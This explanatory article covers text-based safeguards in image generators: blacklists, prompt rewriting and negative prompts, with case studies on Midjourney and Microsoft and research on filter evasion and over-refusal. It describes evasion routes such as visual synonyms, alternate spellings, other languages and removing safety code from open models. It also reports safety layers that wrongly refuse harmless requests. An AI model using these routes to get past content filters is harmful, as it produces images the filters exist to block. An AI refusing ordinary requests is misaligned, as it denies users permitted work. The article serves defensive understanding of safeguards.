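# Blacklists, prompt rewriting and negative prompts as safeguards in text-to-image generation

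## What are these methods, and where in an image generator do they act?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's services produce 4 billion images a week. Generators can also produce gore, racist caricature or fake pornography of a real person, and the companies that run them try to prevent this in several ways.

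Three of those ways work through text. A blacklist (companies also say "blocklist") is a list of words, phrases or concepts that trigger a refusal when they appear in a prompt. Prompt rewriting automatically changes the user's text before the generator receives it. A negative prompt is extra text that names what the picture should not contain and steers the picture away from that content as it forms. None of the three requires retraining the generator, and an operator can usually change any of them in minutes by editing some words. They share the weakness of controlling words rather than the pictures people object to.

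### One prompt's way through the system

Hardly anyone would object to a picture generated from the prompt "an oil painting of a tired knight cleaning his sword", though the prompt mentions a weapon.

The system checks the text first. With a blacklist, software compares the prompt with the list, and if "sword" is on it, the user gets an error message instead of an image of a knight. Large commercial services now tend to use a language model for this check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a pipeline in which a language model compares each request with the company's policy and can refuse it before the generator receives anything. A separate model, trained to reason about the intent of a prompt, then checks all text and images before they reach the generator.

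If the prompt passes, a rewriter may alter it, often for reasons unrelated to safety. Ideogram, whose Ideogram 4 model people can run on their own machines, supplies a "magic prompt" step that expands a short prompt into a longer one. It might add an oak tree and evening light to the prompt about the knight. A rewriter with different instructions could just as easily remove the sword. The same Ideogram pipeline also sends the prompt and the finished picture to Hive, an outside moderation service, for screening.

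The text encoder acts next. It is a neural network that turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. Later stages depend on the embeddings rather than the spelling. A blacklist that contains "sword" won't catch "blade" unless somebody adds that word too, yet the two words may lead the generator to much the same picture. The encoder can be separate from the rest of the generator. In the sample code for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, a generator with downloadable weights, the encoder runs on a remote computer that sends back only the embeddings.

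The embeddings go to the part that makes the picture. In most of the systems discussed here, this is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. The FLUX.2 code uses 50 steps, with a note that 28 can be a good trade-off. A negative prompt passes through the text encoder like any other text, and its embeddings then influence the picture at each of these steps.

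After the picture is generated, an image classifier may check it. Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in much of the research in this field, includes such a classifier, and OpenAI's monitoring model checks every picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also adds metadata and an invisible watermark that identify the picture as AI-made.

A user who gets no picture may not know which stage blocked it. Developers can sometimes find out. For example, Google Cloud returns different codes when its model declines a request, when a filter blocks the prompt and when a filter blocks the image.

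Not every system follows this sequence of parts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation embedded "natively, deep in the architecture" of a model that also handles conversation, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) describes a model that takes text, images, audio and video as input and produces text and images. Blacklists and rewriting carry over easily to such systems because they require only a prompt, but negative prompts, in the sense used here, require a model that predicts noise.

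### Diffusion and guidance

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to a real, captioned image and have a network predict that noise. They adjust the network to reduce the squared error between the prediction and the true noise, and repeat this for many images at every noise level, from faint speckle to pure static. Stable Diffusion's training data included more than 2.3 billion pairs of images and English captions.

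A network trained to predict the noise in an image can make new pictures. The program starts from pure static, has the network predict the noise in it, subtracts a small part of that prediction, and repeats this on the slightly cleaner result. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the small steps are necessary because estimating all the noise at once is extremely hard. The early steps largely settle the composition and the later ones fill in fine detail, so a safeguard that starts late can change only the detail.

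The noise prediction is an array of numbers covering the whole image. In Stable Diffusion, it covers a compressed version of the image, which a decoder network expands into the full picture at the end (*Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation*, 2024). The prediction depends on the text, which is what matters for safeguards. With the knight prompt, the network treats a vaguely helmet-shaped smudge in the static as part of the picture and leaves it out of the noise prediction. With a prompt about a teapot, the network would treat the same smudge as noise, or as the start of a spout.

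Supplying the prompt in this way is usually not enough to get a sharp picture that follows it closely. An earlier remedy, classifier guidance, used a second network that had learned to recognise objects in noisy images, and nudged each step towards whatever that network recognised with more confidence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed that the second network is unnecessary. During training they blanked out the description at random with a fixed probability, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a description and without one. At each step of generation they ran the network both ways and exaggerated the difference:

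guided = unconditional + s × (prompt − unconditional)

Here "prompt" is the noise prediction with the user's prompt, "unconditional" is the prediction with an empty prompt, "guided" is the prediction the program uses, and s is the guidance scale. If the unconditional prediction at one position in the image is 0.10 and the prompt prediction is 0.14, then s = 0 gives 0.10, and the prompt has no effect. With s = 1 the result is 0.14, the same as the prompt prediction. With s = 5 it is 0.10 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.30, which is well beyond both predictions, as the method intends.

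Papers write the rule differently, which can cause confusion when comparing settings. Ho and Salimans have

guided = (1 + w) × prompt − w × unconditional

and multiplying out the first formula with s = 1 + w gives exactly this. Their w = 0 is therefore s = 1, ordinary generation with no exaggeration. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* has the same rule with g for w. Schramowski and colleagues use the form with s, and give the usual range as anything above 0 up to 20. All scales below are in terms of s.

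The method spread fast. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted it. One drawback is that the network has to run twice per step. Ho and Salimans also found that stronger guidance improves the quality of individual pictures but reduces variety. Schramowski and colleagues note that high guidance scales produce visible artifacts, because the exaggerated values fall outside the range used in training.

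If both predictions were perfect, the difference in the brackets would point in the direction that makes an ideal classifier more certain that the picture matches the prompt. Real networks are not perfect, and Ho and Salimans stress that the difference between two learned predictions is in general not the direction that any classifier would give, although it works well in practice. A negative prompt relies on the same kind of difference, since in the standard rule it replaces the empty prompt in the formula. The mathematics therefore does not guarantee that pushing away from the prediction for "violence" removes violence and leaves everything else unchanged.

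### Safeguards that do not work through text

In *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) call negative prompting arguably the most widely used tool for steering a model during generation. The alternatives act on the model before generation or on the finished picture afterward.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | When | Can someone who holds the model's files simply leave it out? |
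|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | the examples the model learns from | before training | no |
| Retraining or editing the model | the model's weights | after training, before release | no |
| Blacklist | the prompt | before generation | yes |
| Prompt rewriting | the prompt | before generation | yes |
| Negative prompt | the noise prediction | during generation | yes |
| Image check | the finished picture | after generation | yes |

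Filtering the training data acts on the source of the problem, the images a model learns from. Stable Diffusion's developers chose not to remove the images that the dataset's makers had marked as potentially inappropriate, and Schramowski and colleagues measured one consequence. They prompted the model with a nationality and the word "body", which a blacklist of sexual terms would not have blocked, and generated 100 images for each of 50 countries. An automatic detector found explicit nudity in an average of 35% of the images per country, and in over 75% of those for Japan. The researchers traced Japan's high rate to the way the dataset depicts Asian women.

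*LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset of the same name, warns that automatic filters are likely to let harmful images through and to remove harmless ones. If a company discovers a gap in its filtering after training, retraining on cleaner data is often impractical at this scale.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a trained model less able to draw a particular thing, either by training it further or by calculating a direct change to its weights. Jain and colleagues write that such methods typically need a collection of prompts or images for each concept, can damage unrelated concepts, and are hard to reverse once the model is in use. A negative prompt avoids at least the last of these problems, because its operator can delete it.

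*OPSD-Erase* (2026) makes the opposing argument that prompt filters, image checkers and guidance work only while the safety code stays in place. Once the code and weights are public, anyone can remove that code and run the model without it. Schramowski and colleagues tested a public website built on Stable Diffusion with prompts whose results the standard image checker withholds, and the site produced the pictures, apparently without restriction. The three text methods therefore make most sense on a service whose operator keeps the model on its own computers. On a downloaded model, they are a convenience for users who want them but do little to stop anyone else.

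Companies generally combine several safeguards. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that it filtered known child sexual abuse material out of its training data with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and then fine-tuned its models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. The licence for its most capable downloadable models also requires whoever runs them to use filters, a legal obligation that takes the place of a technical one.

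### What counts as unsafe

Most policies cover sexual content, violence, hate, self-harm, illegal acts and some depictions of real people, but they differ on what else to include. OpenAI's categories for its 2025–26 image models include extremism and political content, with religious satire in a residual category. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of harmless prompts that look risky, uses nine categories, including copyright and two kinds of privacy. Schramowski and colleagues needed a description of unsafe content that a model could use directly, so they wrote a list of twenty terms, including "hate", "harassment" and "cruelty". The list also includes "weapons" and "blood", so it would cover the knight with his sword and many history paintings.

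Sexual images of children are illegal in most places, and no serious provider disputes that they belong on the list. The people who write the definitions concede that what else to include is a choice. Schramowski and colleagues remark that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings, and Cheng and colleagues say that no universal definition of a harmful prompt exists because values differ so much between cultures.

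Pictures also raise cases that text does not. When Cheng and colleagues used a language model to turn harmless questions into image prompts, a question about how forgery works became a request to show someone forging a signature on a check. They classed the question as harmless and the picture as harmful, though they would have accepted similar acts inside a video game. Another team could reasonably have classed the picture differently, and every error rate in this field depends on such judgments.

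### Two kinds of error, and how researchers count them

Under a given definition of harm, a safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. The second failure is called over-blocking, or "over-refusal" in research papers. Reducing one error often increases the other. OpenAI (2025) measured both when it launched image generation in GPT-4o. Letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the other safeguards, raised the share of tests with no unsafe result from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of harmless requests that were not wrongly refused from 94.1% to 85.6%. Unsafe results therefore fell by about a third, while wrongful refusals more than doubled. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the unsafe pictures were and how many harmless requests a service receives for each harmful one, which can't be determined from these percentages.

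The refusal rate is the share of prompts for which the system returns no usable image. Cheng and colleagues count both error messages and entirely masked images as refusals. A high rate is good for harmful prompts but bad for harmless ones, so the rate is hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used.

Even on harmful prompts, the refusal rate can mislead, because a system may accept the request and draw something harmless. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. The larger of its two models made a safe picture 77.0% of the time, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended with an unsafe picture on the screen. Someone who saw only the 21.9% would think the system let most forbidden pictures through. For sexual content, blocking was more common, with 89.1% blocked and 10.4% drawn safely.

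The 1.09% is an attack success rate, the share of prompts written to defeat a safeguard that still produce the forbidden content. It was measured on one fixed set of deliberately difficult prompts, and OpenAI warns that it does not represent ordinary use. The card doesn't report how many harmless requests were blocked, so readers cannot tell whether the low rate came from blocking too much. An overall rate also doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate figures for what the prompt check catches, what it adds beyond the image check, and what gets past both.

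Two further measures assess picture quality, since rewriting and negative prompts can spoil a harmless picture without blocking it. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts each image into numbers, and FID is the distance between the two sets' averages and spreads; lower is better. The CLIP score uses a network that places images and texts in a common space and measures how close a picture is to its prompt; higher is better. Both scores are calculated over many images, so a safeguard that ruined every picture of a breastfeeding mother but affected nothing else would barely change either score on a general test set.

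Nearly all of these measurements use software to decide whether a picture is unsafe, because people cannot look at tens of thousands of images, but the software also flags harmless images and misses unsafe ones. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), three detectors wrongly flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of a collection of contemporary art that had been censored online, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of a second, more general art collection. *UnsafeBench* (2024) reports that detectors trained only on real photographs do worse on AI-made images, which makes them less reliable for grading image generators. When checking for hateful content, OpenAI's GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless images and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones, while another classifier wrongly flagged 16.6% and missed 30.6%.

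Errors of that size can exceed the attack success rate being measured. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attack prompts produce a hateful image, a true success rate of 10%. If the error rates from *UnsafeBench* applied, the measured rate would be about 47% with GPT-4V and about 22% with the other classifier. Error rates surely vary from one set of images to another, and detectors may do better on nudity than on hate. Cheng and colleagues took the majority vote of three models to reduce the problem. Still, attack success rates from two papers that used different detectors cannot safely be compared, and a gap of a few percentage points between two safeguards may be due only to the detector.

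## How does a prompt blacklist work?

A blacklist is the only one of the three text methods whose decisions a person can check by hand. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a match between the prompt and a blacklist entry.

### From prompt to match

Image companies rarely publish their matching rules. Vendors of general text filters do, and an image service has the same choices to make.

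The software usually starts by normalising the text, which means removing differences that the operator considers irrelevant. It converts capitals to lower case, collapses double spaces and may strip accents. A banned-phrase feature that Google offers for AI assistants makes stripping accents optional. With the option on, the entry "cafe" also matches "café". Each step loses some information. For example, once capitals are removed, the software can't distinguish "Polish furniture" from "polish furniture".

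Next, the software splits the text into words, normally at spaces and punctuation. Its developers have to decide whether "cat-like" is one word or two. Chinese and Japanese text has no spaces between words, so it needs a separate program for this step.

The filter then checks the prompt for entries on the blacklist. Whole-word matching requires a complete word in the prompt to equal the entry, while substring matching also finds the entry inside longer words. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX V3 API*, the reference for a chatbot-building tool, describes both options and lists substring matching as the default. Imperial College London's *Advanced Lesson 1*, a programming tutorial, shows how substring matching can produce false matches, using the example of "red" in "hundred".

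Discord's *Auto Moderation* describes a chat message filter that can match an entry only at the start or end of a word. Its example, "*cat", flags "bobcat" but also "copycat". Stemming reduces words to a common root, so that "lion" also catches "lions". An entry can also be a phrase or a regular expression, a pattern such as "colou?r" that matches both "color" and "colour". Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes lists that accept either exact text or regular expressions.

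When the software finds a banned word, the simplest response is to refuse the prompt. It can instead delete the word and use the rest of the prompt. Protect AI's open-source *Ban Substrings Scanner* has an option to replace banned text with a placeholder. Deletion avoids a refusal but can leave nonsense. For example, if "cat" is banned, "a cat asleep on a windowsill" becomes "a asleep on a windowsill", and the generator has to fill in what is asleep.

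A match can also send the prompt to a slower check. Microsoft's content-filtering service has a setting that controls whether it stops at the first match or goes on to score the text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The service also reports to the operator which entry matched.

### Five words and eight prompts

Suppose a bird-watching society runs an image generator for its members, and its only rule bans pictures of cats, wild or domestic. Its blacklist contains the words "cat", "kitten", "lion", "tiger" and "lynx". The members send eight prompts.

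| Prompt | Asks for a cat? | Substring matching | Whole-word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat asleep on a windowsill | yes | blocks | blocks |
| two lions resting under a tree | yes | blocks | passes (error) |
| a bobcat in fresh snow | yes | blocks | passes (error) |
| a tabby curled up in a basket | yes | passes (error) | passes (error) |
| a field of dandelions at dawn | no | blocks (error) | passes |
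| a delicate porcelain teacup | no | blocks (error) | passes |
| a tiger lily in a glass vase | no | blocks (error) | blocks (error) |
| an empty garden with no cat in sight | no | blocks (error) | blocks (error) |

Substring matching misses one of the four cat prompts and blocks all four harmless ones ("delicate" contains "cat"). Whole-word matching misses three cat prompts and blocks two harmless ones. Each rule makes five errors. The prompts are deliberately awkward, so these error rates don't predict those in ordinary use. But any prompt that contains a blacklist entry as a whole word also contains it as a substring. For any set of prompts, switching from whole-word to substring matching can therefore never increase the misses or reduce the over-blocking.

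The society can repair its whole-word list by adding stemming, which catches "lions" without blocking "dandelions". Adding "bobcat" and "tabby" removes two more misses, although weavers also use "tabby" for a plain weave. An exception for "tiger lily", of the kind that Discord's filter allows, lets the vase prompt through. Only one of the five errors remains, but that is because the society fitted its list to eight prompts it had already read. The list would still miss a new prompt asking for a Siamese on a sofa.

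### When the words don't settle the meaning

The empty garden example is harder to fix, because the listed word appears in full and in its usual sense. Ambiguous words cause similar trouble. A photographer who asks the system to "shoot a portrait" means no harm, but whole-word matching would still block the prompt because "shoot" is a whole word. An exception for "shoot a portrait" wouldn't cover "shoot the bride and groom at sunset", which a wedding photographer might type.

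A blacklist that checks only which words are present must treat "a dog bites a man" and "a man bites a dog" the same way. If the policy forbids one picture and allows the other, the blacklist will get one of them wrong, however its word list is edited. Phrase entries take some account of word order, but someone has to think of each phrase in advance.

A blacklist can also block harmless prompts that quote a listed word or use it for another purpose. The bird-watchers couldn't make a theatre poster for "Cat on a Hot Tin Roof", a play about a family quarrel, because its title contains "cat". An operator might list "bust" and "breast" to block sexual images, but this would also block prompts for a sculpted bust, which shows a head and shoulders, or a leaflet on breast screening.

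Image generators can struggle with negation too. *No*, a help page for the image generator Midjourney, gives "still life gouache painting without any fruit" as an example of a bad prompt and recommends listing unwanted things after a separate "--no" command instead. If a generator tends to draw whatever the prompt mentions, the request for a garden with "no cat in sight" might well produce a cat, so blocking the request would be less of a mistake.

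Midjourney's moderation reads each word after the separate "--no" command independently. It treats "--no modern clothing" as "no modern" and "no clothing", so someone who wanted a medieval scene may get a warning. niji・journey's *My prompt is constantly getting rejected, what am I doing wrong?*, from Midjourney's sister service, lists clothes in a negative prompt first among the common reasons for rejection. Hardly any ordinary blacklist would contain "clothing", but putting the word after "--no" turns it into a request to leave clothing out.

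### Where entries come from

Many blacklist entries come from a platform's content policy. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* count blood, severed limbs and pestilence as gore, and list people in showers under adult content. Turning such a policy into a list of banned words is quick, but the list blocks more than the policy prohibits. Banning "blood" also blocks prompts for blood oranges, and banning "shower" blocks a spring shower over a field.

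Operators can also take entries from existing blacklists or generate them with a language model, according to *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a replacement for word matching. Discord gives its moderators a ready-made list of "Commonly Flagged Words". When the filter launched, TechSpot reported that the default lists covered only English and that Discord kept their contents secret so users couldn't work around them.

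Blacklists written for chat are poorly suited to image generation because they cover what people shouldn't say to each other, whereas an image service has to consider what a word will produce in a picture. Demirkol (2023) gives an unofficial list in *Here is a full list of Midjourney banned words*, with entries such as "transparent", "thick" and "organs". A chat moderator would have little reason to ban "transparent", but in an image prompt it can describe clothes.

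Most of the remaining entries follow incidents and complaints. A user reports a picture, and a moderator looks up the prompt and adds a word to the list. Complaints can also take words off, but I expect lists to grow, because shocking pictures are more likely to make the news than refusals of harmless prompts.

Maintaining a blacklist mostly involves small edits. Microsoft allows each customer up to 10,000 terms across all lists, and changes usually take effect within five minutes. Before adding a word, an operator can test it on past prompts to see which ones it would have blocked. Terms added in an emergency need an end date, or they stay on the list long after the emergency is over.

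### Midjourney's banned words

In February 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that Midjourney refused prompts containing "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and other words for the reproductive system. According to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), the ban was a temporary measure against shocking or gory pictures, and some people who typed the words lost access for a limited time.

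The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) describes how a blacklist blocked Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, from generating a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. She and the article's author, Debbie Nathan, then tried other words. "Liver" and "kidney" were accepted, and "stethoscope" produced antique instruments, but Midjourney refused "speculum", "condom" and "IUD". The British spelling of one refused medical term went through, and the resulting pictures included nudity and injuries, the kind of content the list was meant to block.

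Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". He wanted companies to fix the training data instead, though he acknowledged that this is expensive and slow. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, said he was testing smarter algorithms that wouldn't rely on banned words.

Other terms were banned for political reasons. Holz explained that he cared more about people in China having access to the tool than about satire of Chinese politics. The artist Boucher (2023) found that a prompt that had worked on 5 April 2023 triggered a "banned prompt" warning on 8 July. Typing only "xi" triggered the same warning. Since lower case was enough, the list probably ignored capitals, in which case it would also have blocked a request for a portrait of Louis XI of France.

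In March 2024, journalists asked Midjourney for an image of Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach. AP's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* reports that the first attempt produced a "Banned Prompt Detected" message and the second an abuse alert. GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* quotes a different message for a similar prompt, in which an "AI moderator" judged the prompt "probably" against community standards. Midjourney may have been using both a word list and a model, or switching from one to the other.

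Midjourney's published policy doesn't settle whether it still checks prompts word by word. In an older version of its guidelines, which held pictures to a PG-13 standard, Midjourney said only that it would block some text automatically. The 2026 guidelines extend this to images and add that an input that gets through is not necessarily allowed. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an archive of companies' terms, shows that clause still in place on 11 September 2026. Neither version includes a word list. In its help page on video, Midjourney warns that "seemingly innocent prompts may be blocked", though users aren't charged for them. Midjourney reads "--no" word by word, which suggests that some word-level checking survives, but outsiders can't tell how much.

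### Microsoft's additions in March 2024

The Microsoft case shows how quickly an incident can lead to new blacklist entries. According to The Decoder (2024), Shane Jones, an AI engineer at the company, had volunteered to look for weaknesses in its image tool, Copilot Designer, which he had not helped build. In early March 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Stuff (2024) cites a CNBC report that the tool had produced images of demons and monsters alongside terms about abortion rights, and of teenagers with assault rifles.

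Within days, Microsoft blocked "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff tried these prompts and confirmed the refusals. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* also lists the misspelling "pro choce" as blocked, so either the typo was on the list or the matching allowed small differences. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted by Neowin, said the company was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments" and adding controls.

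The model added demons to pictures for the prompt "pro choice" without being asked to, and the new blacklist entries did not change the model. They blocked some prompts known to produce bad pictures, but also kept people on both sides of a political topic from making pictures about it. The Decoder notes that users could still generate violent car crashes and Disney characters. Phrase entries can also block harmless prompts. If the software turns hyphens into spaces, "four twenty" also matches "four twenty-year-old hikers".

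### Why operators still use lists

Liu and colleagues call blacklists "cheap and easy", though they think the method often fails, and contrast them with language-model filters, which need heavy computing. Blacklists do need little computing. With whole-word matching, a twelve-word prompt needs twelve look-ups, however long the list, because a standard data structure called a hash table can find an entry without going through the others. Checking every two-word and three-word phrase as well adds 11 and 10 look-ups, for 33 in all. Refusing a prompt also saves the computing needed to generate an image.

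A list is also predictable, because the same prompt gets the same answer until somebody edits the list, and the operator can point to the entry responsible. This makes lists easier to audit, even from outside. Rockwell and Nathan could show that Midjourney treated a speculum differently from a stethoscope because they could change one word at a time and get a clear response. A critic can learn much less from an "AI moderator" that finds a prompt "probably" unacceptable. *Prompts can't be processed*, a help page for Adobe's Firefly generator, tells users who see the error "We can't process this prompt" to reword it. Naming the offending word would help them more, but it would also help anyone trying to work out what is on the list.

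Being able to change a blacklist quickly matters most in an emergency. If a model draws monsters beside a political slogan, for example, a crude block may be reasonable until the company can stop the model itself from doing so.

Many wrongful refusals happen because the software treats a match as final. Suppose 3 prompts in 100 contain a listed word. If the software sends those three to a language model for a second check, the operator runs the slower check on only 3% of traffic, and the wedding photographer probably gets her picture. But the other 97 prompts aren't checked again, so a prompt that contains no listed word, such as the one for the tabby in its basket, still gets through.

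## What does a word list miss, and can a list match meaning instead?

A prompt for a tabby in its basket gets past the bird-watchers' blacklist because nobody listed the word "tabby", and adding the word easily fixes that. It is harder to block a prompt that leads to an unsafe picture but contains no word worth listing. Prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion suggest that such prompts are common.

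### Mild words, unsafe pictures

Schramowski and colleagues collected prompts of this kind in a test set called I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". They started from seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They described these with 26 keywords and phrases, such as "bullying" and "theft", and looked each one up on Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion pictures along with their prompts. For each keyword they took the prompts behind the top 250 pictures. Some pictures turned up under several keywords, and after removing duplicates they had 4,703 different prompts.

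Lexica's search compares the keyword with the pictures rather than with the prompts. A prompt could therefore enter I2P without containing the keyword or a synonym, as long as its picture resembled what the keyword describes. Because the researchers chose prompts by their pictures, they could check whether a prompt's wording indicated that its picture would be inappropriate.

Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, rated only 1.5% of the prompts (about 70) as toxic. But when Stable Diffusion 1.4 made ten pictures from each prompt without safeguards, two image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures as inappropriate. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. A prompt's toxicity score was only weakly related to how often its pictures were inappropriate.

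The 39% is probably somewhat too high, because one of the classifiers, Q16, tends to flag unobjectionable pictures. It was trained on Americans' ratings of how immoral or praiseworthy photographs looked. The researchers estimate a false-alarm rate of roughly 9%. If that is right and the classifiers miss nothing, the true share is about 33%. Both figures are for prompts that the researchers chose because of their pictures, so neither is an estimate for ordinary use.

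The 1.5% is easier to misread, because Perspective API rates text the way a moderator of online comments would. A prompt for "corpses on a battlefield at dusk" contains no insult, but a blacklist written for images could include "corpses" and block it. I2P is therefore strong evidence against borrowing a list from chat moderation, but it doesn't measure how much a list made for images would catch.

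Schramowski and colleagues had first tried prompts from an existing collection of toxic sentences. The classifiers flagged 40% of the resulting pictures, about the same share as for I2P, although many of those pictures showed little more than jumbled letters.

A text filter can also flag prompts that produce harmless pictures. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company first trained a classifier for sexual content on pictures labelled by whether a text filter had flagged their prompts. Enough flagged prompts produced safe pictures that the wrong labels made the classifier worse. OpenAI then corrected the labels using a Microsoft service that examines the pictures themselves. On one test set, the classifier's false alarm rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while the share of sexual pictures it caught barely changed (87.6% before, 87.4% after).

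OpenAI also found harmless prompts that occasionally led an early version of DALL·E 3 to produce suggestive pictures. One asked for a person enjoying a picnic in a park, with snacks on a checkered blanket. No text filter can help with that prompt, however well it handles language, because the request is innocent and the model adds the suggestive content.

The same document describes "visual synonyms", harmless words for something that looks like forbidden content. For the bird-watchers, a visual synonym might be "a small whiskered animal purring on a cushion", which doesn't mention a cat but will almost certainly produce one. OpenAI took visual synonyms as a sign that prompt checks are weak on their own and need other layers behind them. A filter that matched meaning could catch the purring animal, though not the picnic, because the animal's meaning is in the text.

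### How far a longer list gets

Operators usually respond to a missed prompt by adding words to the list. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, measured the benefit of longer lists, though for filtering training data rather than prompts. They wanted to know whether developers can find and remove every picture of a child before training a model, so that the model can't combine children with sexual content. One way to look for such pictures is to search their captions for words that mean "child".

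The researchers made three lists. The shortest had only "child" and "children". The second had 211 entries, including common synonyms and misspellings. The third had 556, including words that also have other meanings, such as "monkey" and "cub". The researchers labelled 1,985 pictures by hand from a large web collection of pictures with faces, then tested the lists on captions from that collection.

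| Method | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words, whole-word matching | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 211 entries, whole-word matching | 28.3% | 2.7% |
| 556 entries, whole-word matching | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 556 entries, substring matching | 37.6% | 14.8% |
| Language model reading the caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Commercial age estimator looking at the picture | 86.1% | 7.1% |

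The first 209 additions to the word list raised the share of children found by almost 23 percentage points. The next 345 raised it by about 4 points and increased false alarms by half. Substring matching raised it by another 5 points but more than tripled false alarms, partly because it flagged words such as "celebration", which contains "brat". With the longest list and substring matching, about three out of four flagged pictures had no child in them.

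Someone who captions a family photograph "Summer 2014" doesn't mention the children in it, but someone who wants children in a generated picture normally has to ask for them. Creţu and colleagues' figures, which come from captions, therefore probably exaggerate how much a list would miss in prompts. Given the same captions, the language model found about twice as many children as the longest list did with whole-word matching, so many captions contained clues that the list couldn't use. The model still missed about a third of the children, and many of those captions may have contained no usable clue.

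### The same request in another language

A list written in English misses some Dutch prompts it should block and blocks others that are harmless. The entry "blood" doesn't match "bloed", while the entry "die" matches one of the most common words in Dutch, where it means "that" or "who". An operator can write a list for every language or translate each prompt before checking it.

In *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Pladet (2024) compared refusals of English and Dutch prompts. He had language models write 500 violent and 500 sexual prompts in English, had ChatGPT translate them into Dutch, and sent both versions to DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

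DALL·E 3 refused almost the same number of sexual prompts in English (474) and Dutch (470), but it refused more violent prompts in Dutch (332) than in English (227). It translates foreign prompts into English and rewrites them, which may explain why Dutch offered no easy way around its filters, but not why it refused more violent prompts in Dutch. Pladet found that rewriting generally lowered a prompt's toxicity score but didn't for the Dutch violent prompts, which may be part of the reason.

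Stable Diffusion blocked 288 of the English sexual prompts but only 57 of the Dutch ones. Pladet concludes that its moderation works better in English, which is doubtful because the built-in check looks at the finished picture, so the prompt's language can affect it only through what the model draws. The model learned mainly from English captions, and Pladet notes that it often seemed not to understand the Dutch. A prompt the model doesn't understand is less likely to produce a picture with anything to block. Stable Diffusion blocked none of the violent prompts in either language.

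The thesis provides little direct evidence about word lists because neither system relied on one alone. It does show that the refusal rate for other users can be much higher or lower than the rate measured in English.

### A list of concepts instead of words

The text encoder gives "cat" and "tabby" similar embeddings, so an operator could keep the list but match by meaning. Software would compare the prompt's embeddings with those of each entry and refuse the prompt if any were too similar.

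Liu and colleagues tested this simple version with two standard similarity measures. On an even mix of safe and unsafe prompts, the two measures were right only 63% of the time, even when the unsafe prompts contained a listed word. A prompt's embeddings reflect everything in it. In "a man gets murdered", only the last word relates to the concept "murder", and in a longer prompt, descriptions of scenery and lighting can outweigh it.

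Liu and colleagues propose Latent Guard, which adds a small trained layer on top of the text encoder to pick out the relevant part. Building it takes four steps.

The first step is to make a list of concepts with examples. The researchers used a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to generate 723 harmful concepts, with 578 for training and 145 held back for testing. For each concept, Mixtral wrote captions of up to 20 words that had to contain the exact concept word. It then rewrote every caption to remove the harmful part, so "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". The full dataset, called CoPro (for "concepts and prompts"), has 226,104 prompts.

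Next, the text encoder converts both the concept and the prompt into embeddings, with a separate set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The added layer uses a standard technique called cross-attention to decide how much each token of the prompt matters for the concept in question:

weights = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d)

Here Q is a set of numbers that the layer calculates from the concept, K is a similar set calculated from the prompt, and d is the number of values per token, 128 in the final design. Multiplying Q by K gives a high score where a prompt token fits the concept, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For the concept "murder", the layer should give "murdered" a large weight and "man" a small one. The layer then combines the tokens according to these weights into one embedding for the whole prompt, so the same prompt gets a different embedding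 for each concept on the list.

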